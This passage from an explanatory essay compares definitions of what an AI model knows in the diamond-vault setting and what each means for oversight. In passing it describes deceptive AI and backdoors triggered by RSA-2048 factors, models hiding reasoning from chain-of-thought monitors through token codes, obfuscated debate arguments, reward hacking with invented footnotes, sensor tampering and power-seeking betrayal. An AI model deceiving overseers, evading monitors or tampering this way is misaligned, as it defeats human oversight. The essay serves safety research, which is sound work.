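This formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in the products. Xu and colleagues prove that, for readers of this kind, usable information is the amount of variation explained. The state therefore contains most of the usable information it could, but for 26 × 37 the formula gives 463 instead of 962. Applying this definition requires deciding how much usable information counts as knowing and which readers to allow.

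L-knowledge includes the product because a short program can multiply two small numbers. Trainability includes it because people can label as many products as they like, though a model trained on those labels may be learning to multiply rather than reporting something it already knew. Behavioural dependence excludes it because nothing the model does with the bill relies on the total until someone asks for it. A model might know that it can multiply without knowing that it knows this product, so that entry in the table is "depends".

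The factors of RSA-2048 get a "yes" for checking, even though nobody has factored the number, because a single division would verify any proposed factor. They get a "no" for trainability. Anyone can create labels by multiplying two large primes and recording them, but nobody knows of a training method that would use those labels to produce a model that factors such numbers. Being able to verify an answer, or to produce examples of it, therefore seems to be little evidence that a model has it.

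For L-knowledge, the answer depends on $L$, because a threshold high enough for an ordinary probe also lets in trial division.

### The early queen

The fact the chess program is supposed to know could be that it brings its queen out early, which is a fact about the program, or that the queen *should* come out early, which is what the rival programmer said it "thinks". The table uses the first, except in the row for behavioural dependence, where the second makes more sense.

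People can check the habit by watching a few games. With only one program, the habit never varies, so the answer under L-knowledge is "yes" too easily. A fairer test uses many programs like the toy one with three rules, each giving its own number of points, $m$ for every empty square in reach and $t$ for every enemy threatened. After both sides have moved their king's pawn, queen to f3 scores $14m + t$, and no move by another piece scores more than $8m + t$. The queen therefore comes out whenever $m$ is above zero, whatever the value of $t$. Someone who can read the rules only has to look at $m$, so the answer is still "yes".

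A probe on a single program's activations cannot detect the habit, because no state of the program varies with it. Under the usable-information definition, the classification therefore depends on whether $X$ is one program's running state or the rules of many programs. The habit is spread out in a running program, but someone comparing the designs of many programs can read it very easily.

The early queen gets a "no" under behavioural dependence for a different reason. The program's habit of bringing out its queen is an accident, and it would do the same if the move were a terrible idea. The many narrow rules that Llama 3 8B uses to subtract are at least as spread out as this habit, but training kept them because they helped the model get the right answers. The model's output also varies with the difference between the numbers, so by this definition it knows that difference.

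The toy program cannot report anything, so whether it can be trained to do so depends on what additions one allows. By contrast, some language models that had learned to make risky choices could describe themselves as inclined to take risks, without any training in self-description.

### Behind the screen

By assumption, the predictor's activations track the diamond's position behind a screen that never comes down. If they encode it simply enough for a linear probe to read, every definition based on reading gives a "yes". Behavioural dependence gives a "no" because the footage is the same wherever the diamond is.

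The example is plausible because networks do carry information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on sentences in mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

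Much of this information came from an earlier stage of training, because the networks started with word representations already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random representations instead, in networks trained on the ordinary task, accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. Something similar could happen in the vault if a feature the predictor learned while the camera could see the diamond keeps working after the screen goes up. The history matters for trainability because people can label the diamond's position before the screen goes up and hope that a probe trained on those labels stays accurate afterwards. The results with Alice and Bob are encouraging on this point, but nobody can label what happens behind the screen, so nobody will find out if the probe goes wrong there.

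Checking gives a "no" for the same reason, but that answer can change even if the predictor doesn't. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody knowingly observed it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the right part of the sky in September 1846. A hole in the screen would similarly let someone observe the diamond.

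### Cost and use

Usable information, restricted probes and L-knowledge all limit the effort allowed to extract a fact, through the family of readers, the type of probe, or $L$. Until someone chooses that limit, these definitions don't classify facts in the middle of the range, such as the combined fact and the short calculation. Trainability also requires effort, in the form of labels and training. Checking limits the work people have to do but not the work the model does. Counting anything inferable sets no limit, so it doesn't distinguish between the six examples.

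Behavioural dependence is the only definition that requires the model to use the fact, while knowing that one knows requires the model to keep track of its own knowledge.

Some definitions are simply stricter than others. In the table, L-knowledge includes everything that the linear probe or behavioural dependence includes, and more besides. Three pairs, however, disagree in both directions:

| Pair | Only the one named first gives "yes" | Only the other gives "yes" |
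|---|---|---|
| Behavioural dependence and restricted probe | Diamond in the vault | Behind the screen |
| Checking and restricted probe | 26 × 37, factors of RSA-2048, early queen | Behind the screen |
| Checking and usable information | Factors of RSA-2048 | Behind the screen |

The definitions would disagree less if the reader were more powerful. A probe with a hidden layer can detect that the diamond is in the vault, and a reader with unlimited computing power could factor RSA-2048. However powerful the reader, the definitions would still disagree about the diamond behind the screen, because the predictor has the information but doesn't use it, and people have no way to check it.

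## What the choice of definition changes for oversight

Demski described two ways the vault's system could fail the people who rely on it, which he called malign use and malign negligence. In malign use, the system acts on a fact that people lack and carries out a plan that looks good to them but isn't. For example, it might use an undetectable exploit to launch itself and the diamond into space. The sensors would show nothing wrong, but anyone who went to fetch the diamond would find an empty building. In malign negligence, the system fails to act on a fact it could have taken into account, as when it registers a theft but does nothing because its reward is unaffected.

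Defining knowledge by behavioural dependence suits an overseer who wants to catch malign use, because the definition covers the facts a harmful plan depends on. It is almost useless against negligence, because a system neglects a fact precisely when its behaviour does not depend on that fact. Demski wanted L-knowledge for cases of negligence. If the system has L-knowledge of the theft, a slightly different version of it could have acted on the fact, and people can use the reporter's answers to reward that version. Without L-knowledge, the better version would take too much computation to run or be too hard to find.

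The table compares five definitions. The last column is for cases like the combined fact about the diamond.

| Definition | Fact that a harmful plan uses | Theft that the system represents but ignores | Theft that it could work out but has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural dependence | Yes | No | No |
| Linear probe | If the probe can read it | If the probe can read it | Usually not |
| L-knowledge | Probably | Yes | If the work is cheap enough |
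| Knowing that one knows | Not always | Not always | No |
| Anything inferable from the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An overseer who cares only about malign use can therefore use a fairly narrow definition. One who also wants to catch negligence must include facts the system never used, and decide how much work the system should have done to derive them. People judge each other similarly. A night guard who ignores a broken window is negligent, but hardly anyone would blame her for failing to deduce the burglary from a month of electricity bills.

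### Deception without knowing the truth

Demski also suggested that to deceive someone, a system must know that a slightly different version of itself could tell the truth. If he is right, an overseer who is mainly worried about deception only needs to look for facts that the system knows it knows.

Ordinary lies fit this description. A guard who has seen the empty pedestal and reports that the diamond is safe knows that she could have reported the theft. Bluffing also fits, with a small adjustment. A guard who falsely claims to have checked the vault doesn't know whether the diamond is there, but she knows that she could admit she never looked.

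The human simulator is a harder case because it can give a person's mistaken answer without representing an honest alternative, and perhaps without using the predictor's information about the theft. It has not deceived anyone by Demski's test, but people end up with the same false belief as if it had.

Evan Hubinger described a more extreme case in *Nuances with ascription universality*. In his example, an AI system deliberately deceives its programmers, and someone replaces it with a table of its outputs for every possible input. The table gives the same deceptive answers, but looking up an entry involves no thought about the truth or about anyone's beliefs. Hubinger did not expect real AI systems to be giant tables, but he thought something similar could happen when a powerful system trains a second one to reproduce its behaviour, because the second system could inherit harmful responses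 without the reasoning that led to them.

Demski's claim is plausible if deception means an intention to mislead. But an overseer who used it as a safety standard would approve both the human simulator and the table. Demski expected that this narrower goal might provide weaker guarantees.

### The cost of counting too much

Demski also claims that a definition of knowledge can safely include too much. This is correct if the only concern is that the reporter will leave something out, and if the broad definition includes everything the narrow one does.

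But there are a great many facts to derive. Five yes-or-no facts have $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations of answers. A yes-or-no question about them sorts those combinations into two groups, and there are

$$2^{32} \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

ways of doing that. No reporter could usefully list the answers to all of them, even for just five facts. It would have to wait for questions, and then the overseer has to think of the one that matters. Some single answers are also too expensive, such as the factors of a number painted on the wall.

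An impossible standard can also undermine training. Suppose people penalise the reporter whenever it fails to answer a question whose answer follows from the predictor's state. When the reporter cannot feasibly work out the answer, it scores better by guessing than by reporting that it cannot tell. It can make acceptable guesses with little computation by predicting what people would believe, so the penalty pushes it towards the human simulator.

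A broad definition also makes it harder to judge whether the model is honest. Suppose a reporter spends ten hours analyzing the blueprints in the predictor's state and finds a flaw in the vault's lock. The owner should repair the lock, whether or not the predictor had noticed the flaw. But if the overseer concludes that the predictor knew about the flaw and did not report it, they may distrust or retrain a system that concealed nothing. Demski's claim is therefore much more defensible for someone who wants to know about the vault than for someone deciding whether to trust the system.

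### Facts that a model works out after the audit

Suppose an overseer audits a model before release and finds no sign that it represents a blind spot in the vault's cameras. The model does represent the floor plan and the angle of each camera, so the blind spot is merely computable. A month later, someone asks the model to plan a route for a cleaning robot, and the model works out which parts of the floor the cameras cannot see. The audit was accurate at the time, but it no longer describes what the model represents.

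Testing the model on more tasks helps only if the calculation is common. Suppose the model works out the blind spot in one task out of 100,000, and the audit covers 1,000 tasks. The chance that it happens at least once during the audit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

If the model then carries out 10 million tasks after release, it will work out the blind spot about 100 times. A definition that counts facts the model can derive with little computation would have put the blind spot on the overseer's list before release. To be useful here, the definition has to set its limit on computation by how much the model can use in deployment, which may be far more than it used during the audit.

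The auditor can't determine some facts either. For example, a model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody can supply the factors, so the model will pass every test. Even an overseer who knew everything the model currently knows might not foresee the change in behavior, because the model may never have computed what it would do.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to test a model on descriptions of situations, which he called pseudo-inputs, as well as on actual inputs. A tester could specify "the model sees the correct factors of RSA-2048" without producing the factors, then use tools for examining the model's internals to find out how it would respond. Testers would have to restrict which descriptions they allow, since no model could pass on the description "the model kills everyone". They would also need a way to work out how a model would respond to an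 input they cannot write down, which would be difficult because these tools do not yet work well even on ordinary inputs.

### Reading the reasoning as the model writes it

An overseer can also watch for new conclusions while the model is working. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). If a harmful plan needs more successive steps than an ordinary language model can fit into one forward pass, the model has to do some of the work in its chain of thought, where a person or another model can read it.

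The distinction between represented and merely computable facts therefore has a practical use. If the model already represents the blind spot, an overseer needs a probe or some other way to look inside the model, because it can use the fact without writing it down. If the model has to work out the blind spot in many steps, a monitor may see it do so, and nobody has to decide whether the model "knew" beforehand.

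The argument shows that the text must carry the intermediate results, but not that people will be able to recognise them. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its choice of one token can carry up to

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits},$$

which is enough to encode any whole number below 100,000 as an ordinary-looking word. A model would have to learn such a code. Training could encourage one by penalising the model for writing down suspicious thoughts while still rewarding it for the results. More often, perhaps, the text will simply be an incomplete account of the reasoning.

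Models also differ in how much they can do in a single pass. Those that can do more need to write less, and a model that feeds its activations back into its own layers, as Ouro-1.4B does, can take extra steps without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity for monitoring fragile for reasons like these, and urged developers to consider how their training and design decisions affect it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

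### Conclusions without a short argument

Even a complete and readable chain of thought may end in an intuition that nobody can check, such as "this plan will probably fail".

Debate is one proposal for judging claims that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides who has the better case. In a recursive debate, one debater splits the question into smaller ones and answers each. The opponent disputes one of those answers, and the process repeats on that smaller question until the debate reaches one the person can judge without help. If the conclusion is false, at least one of the smaller answers should be false too, and an honest opponent should find it.

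*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to win a debate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible divisors, up to the square root of the number, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Of these claims, 999 are true and one is false. The honest debater can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so neither debater knows which range contains one. If the judge does not understand the test, the honest debater can only pick a range at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim.

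If the judge believed the honest debater's protest that there is a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could make the same protest against any long argument, including a sound one. A debater with a reliable intuition is in much the same position as one with a test that the judge cannot follow. It correctly expects the plan to fail but cannot find the one bad step among the hundreds in its opponent's argument.

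*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, still splits the question into claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 99.9%. The doubts add up to

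$$1{,}000 \times 0.1\% = 100\%,$$

so the estimator can be almost sure of every individual claim and still hold that one of them is false. The prover gains from a challenge only if it can distinguish the false claim from the true ones, which it cannot feasibly do either.

If the prover hides a flaw again in the next round, the estimator's probability will be off by at most $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the number of claims, so the errors across all $q$ claims add up to at most $1/q$. With 1,000 claims, the error is at most one in a million per claim and one in a thousand in total.

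The method constrains honest provers too, because their arguments have to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An honest prover with only an intuition still has to break it down into claims, and there may be no good way to do so. One researcher admired the proofs but thought they should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. The estimator does let a debate use a well-calibrated intuition without anyone having to justify it, which ordinary recursive debate does not allow.

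### Exploiting a fact that nothing represents

A system can also exploit a fact that appears neither in its text nor in its activations. Suppose that the people who rate a language model's answers are impressed by footnotes but never check them. Training strengthens whatever leads to higher ratings, so the model learns to add footnotes, some of them invented. The model's behaviour exploits the raters' habit, though the model need not represent the habit or the raters. If it doesn't, a reporter limited to represented facts can't report the habit. The overseer could find the problem by checking the footnotes or studying the ratings, but not by extracting everything the model knows.

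The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied a more worrying version, in which a search selects actions that fool the sensors and the predictor cannot tell these from good ones. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this to a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random whole number $a$ below $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$:

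$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

Primes always pass. With $a = 2$, for example, 7 passes because $2^7 = 128$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails because $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

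Suppose people define a prime as any number that passes the Fermat test, and search for a large number that passes and also has some other property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Nothing in the test's computation distinguishes such a number from a prime. Similarly, a predictor might forecast reassuring footage both when people are safe and when someone has tampered with the cameras, and have no usable internal sign of which is the case. ARC considers this an extremely strange situation, in which the predictor in some sense "doesn't know" about the tampering and is unable to answer honestly.

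L-knowledge gives a surprising answer here. Better tests can recognise Carmichael numbers quickly. One of them uses the fact that $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561. Squaring 67 gives

$$67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1,$$

which leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 560 could have such a square, so 561 is not prime. Since there is a fairly short and fast program for this, a system that has the number in its trace has L-knowledge that it is not prime. But people knew the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found the better ones, and training might likewise produce the predictor without ever finding the program that detects tampering. The definition then counts the fact as known, and the overseer still hears nothing about it.

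ARC is reluctant to excuse such a failure on the grounds that the system did not know what it was doing. The concept of knowledge is so vague that people could use it to excuse almost any failure they did not understand. One alternative is to make the sensors so robust that random actions would almost never fool them. Successful tampering would then require a process aimed at tampering, which might be easier to detect than the tampering itself.

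### Being better informed than the model

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposed a standard for overseers called ascription universality. An overseer meets it for a given computation if the overseer is better informed than that computation under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. Applying the standard therefore does not require anyone to settle which facts a model knows. This would help if a model copied a story from an obscure book. An overseer who is smarter than the model but cannot search every book might miss the plagiarism. If it is reasonable to ascribe to the model the belief that the story comes from that book, a universal overseer has to know this too.

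People ascribe beliefs to the overseeing system simply by asking it questions and accepting its answers as what it believes. Christiano allows several methods for ascribing beliefs to the other computation. People could interpret its answers, or treat a chess program as trying to win and infer what it must believe about the value of a pawn. They could also examine how its behaviour depends on the facts, as in behavioural dependence. These methods may disagree, and the overseeing system has to do at least as well as all of them.

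"Better informed" cannot mean more accurate on every question. A forecaster who sees dark clouds will raise her estimate of the chance of rain, and on a day that stays dry she will have done worse than someone who never looked up. Christiano instead defines the term from the point of view of a judge. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the judge's estimates, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for those of the overseeing system, and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those that someone has ascribed to the computation. Let $\Phi$ be a piece of information about the last two sets of estimates. Then $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominates $\mathbb{E}^2$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple $\Phi$,

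$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

For the vault, $X$ could be 1 if the diamond is inside and 0 if it is not. Suppose the judge learns that the overseeing system puts the chance that the diamond is inside at 90%, while one reading of the predictor's state puts it at 20%. The condition requires her own estimate to be 90%. Learning the predictor's supposed beliefs should never lead her to trust them over the overseeing system.

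No fixed system could dominate every computation, so the overseeing system can be slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees. It may also get access to that computation, including a neural network's weights and training data. This removes the need to decide some borderline cases, such as whether the predictor knows that the diamond is inside the vault or that 26 × 37 is 962, because the overseeing system can work out such facts itself.

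A practical system cannot feasibly factor RSA-2048. If a reasonable ascription could credit a computation with knowing the factors because it stores the number, no practical system would be universal. Christiano's informal rule is that the ascription must not do the "hard work" itself. That clearly excludes factoring, but someone still has to decide how much work is too much. For example, a computation might simulate every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. Working out what Alice is doing from the atoms could be hard, and Christiano was unsure whether a reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice to the simulation. He assumed for the sake of argument that one would.

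One commenter objected that nobody can in general deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs, for the same reason that nobody can deduce its preferences, so the interpreter ends up choosing the beliefs. Christiano replied that he was not assuming there is a fact about what a system believes. He would even let people ascribe opinions about what pleases God to a program that adds numbers, because arbitrary beliefs do not make a computation harder to dominate, and only work that makes the beliefs accurate does. This is a good answer to silly ascriptions, but it does not help when the method of interpretation produces accurate beliefs by doing the calculation itself.

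The overseeing system can rely on an intuition that has a good record, even without an argument for it, but the record alone doesn't justify trusting the intuition about claims nobody can check. Suppose a mathematician's intuitions about theorems have always proved correct when someone could check them. The intuitions may be reliable in general or only where people can check, and the record fits both hypotheses equally well. To trust the intuitions about uncheckable claims, the overseeing system needs some other reason to think they are reliable in general, just as people need a reason to expect a direct translator rather than a human simulator.

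The definition also depends on the judge. If she thinks of a random number and tells nobody, the overseeing system has to know it too, or the condition fails when $X$ is that number. Christiano considered this dependence a defect of his approach and hoped a better definition would avoid it.

Hubinger's lookup table shows that it also matters which computation the overseer examines. An overseer who examines only the table finds hardly any beliefs to compete with, and may wrongly conclude that the table is safe. Christiano replied that the overseer should be better informed than the training process that produced the table. That seems right, and it would also help with the invented footnotes, since the ratings contain evidence of the raters' habit. But the overseer then has to decide which beliefs it can reasonably ascribe to a training process, which is no easier than deciding what the model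 knows.

### Checking for the usual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to investigate why a model produced a particular output without settling what the model believes. As ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes it, people start with situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. They try to explain, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, why it forecasts a diamond in those situations. When it forecasts a diamond in a new situation, they check whether the same explanation applies.

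Suppose the picture normally shows the diamond because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason, which is that the robber made the fake to look like the original. That change of reason would set off the alarm even if the replica were perfect down to the last atom. Nobody has to decide whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, or translate the predictor's state into human terms.

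In practice there will be many usual reasons, and people will not know which of them are good. Suppose that in the training data, the lock accounts for 60% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, guards account for 39.5%, and an unidentified reason accounts for 0.5%. People are confident that tampering accounts for less than 1%. ARC proposes considering every set of reasons that explains at least 99% of the cases. Two sets qualify here, one containing the lock and the guards and the other containing all three reasons. If the guards saved the diamond in a new situation, both sets explain why it appears on camera. If the unidentified reason was responsible, the lock and the guards do not explain it, and the system raises an alarm. The alarm may be false, because a rare reason can be innocent.

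A bigger problem is that people sometimes want an AI system to succeed for a new reason. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training data, a clever defence against a robber is as unusual as tampering. One researcher who had worked at ARC imagined a robber sending a swarm of nanobots and an AI system building its own swarm to shoot them down. It is hard to say whether the diamond then stays in the vault for the usual reason. The researcher also feared that a slightly different drill might set off an alarm, while colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger situations. They could not settle the matter because they had no working algorithm to test.

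ARC's suggested solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally the camera and plate readings agree because the diamond affects both. This is still true when a new kind of defence keeps the diamond in place. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings agree only because of the robber. The overseer can therefore look for the nearest common cause of the two readings and raise an alarm if it isn't the diamond.

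Borderline cases arise again in deciding what counts as the same reason. Counting daylight and lamplight as different reasons would cause constant false alarms, while accepting "the predictor expected a diamond in the picture" as a reason would mean no alarms at all. A model that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power is especially hard to classify. One could describe its betrayal as a change of reasons, from giving useful answers to harming people, or say that its reason never changed, because it always did whatever would bring it more power.

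The method is also better suited to malign use than to negligence. If a screen blocks the camera throughout the training data, the usual explanation for the footage is the film on the screen. That explanation still applies after a thief takes the diamond, so the method raises no alarm, even if the predictor's activations track the theft perfectly.

Researchers have tried simple versions of mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" language models like those of Mallen and colleagues. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that detectors could separate normal from anomalous behaviour very well on some tasks, but no detector did so on every task. Other methods for getting true answers where humans can't supervise have similar limits. In a stress test Anthropic published in 2026, no technique reliably handled all three difficulties the researchers built into their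 datasets.

In theory, the method depends on a conjecture that an efficient procedure can distinguish any two sufficiently different mechanisms. ARC had no clear counterexample, since even Carmichael numbers and primes can be told apart with better tests. But the post gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. If the conjecture is false, the diamond could appear on camera for an unusual reason that no feasible examination of the predictor would reveal.
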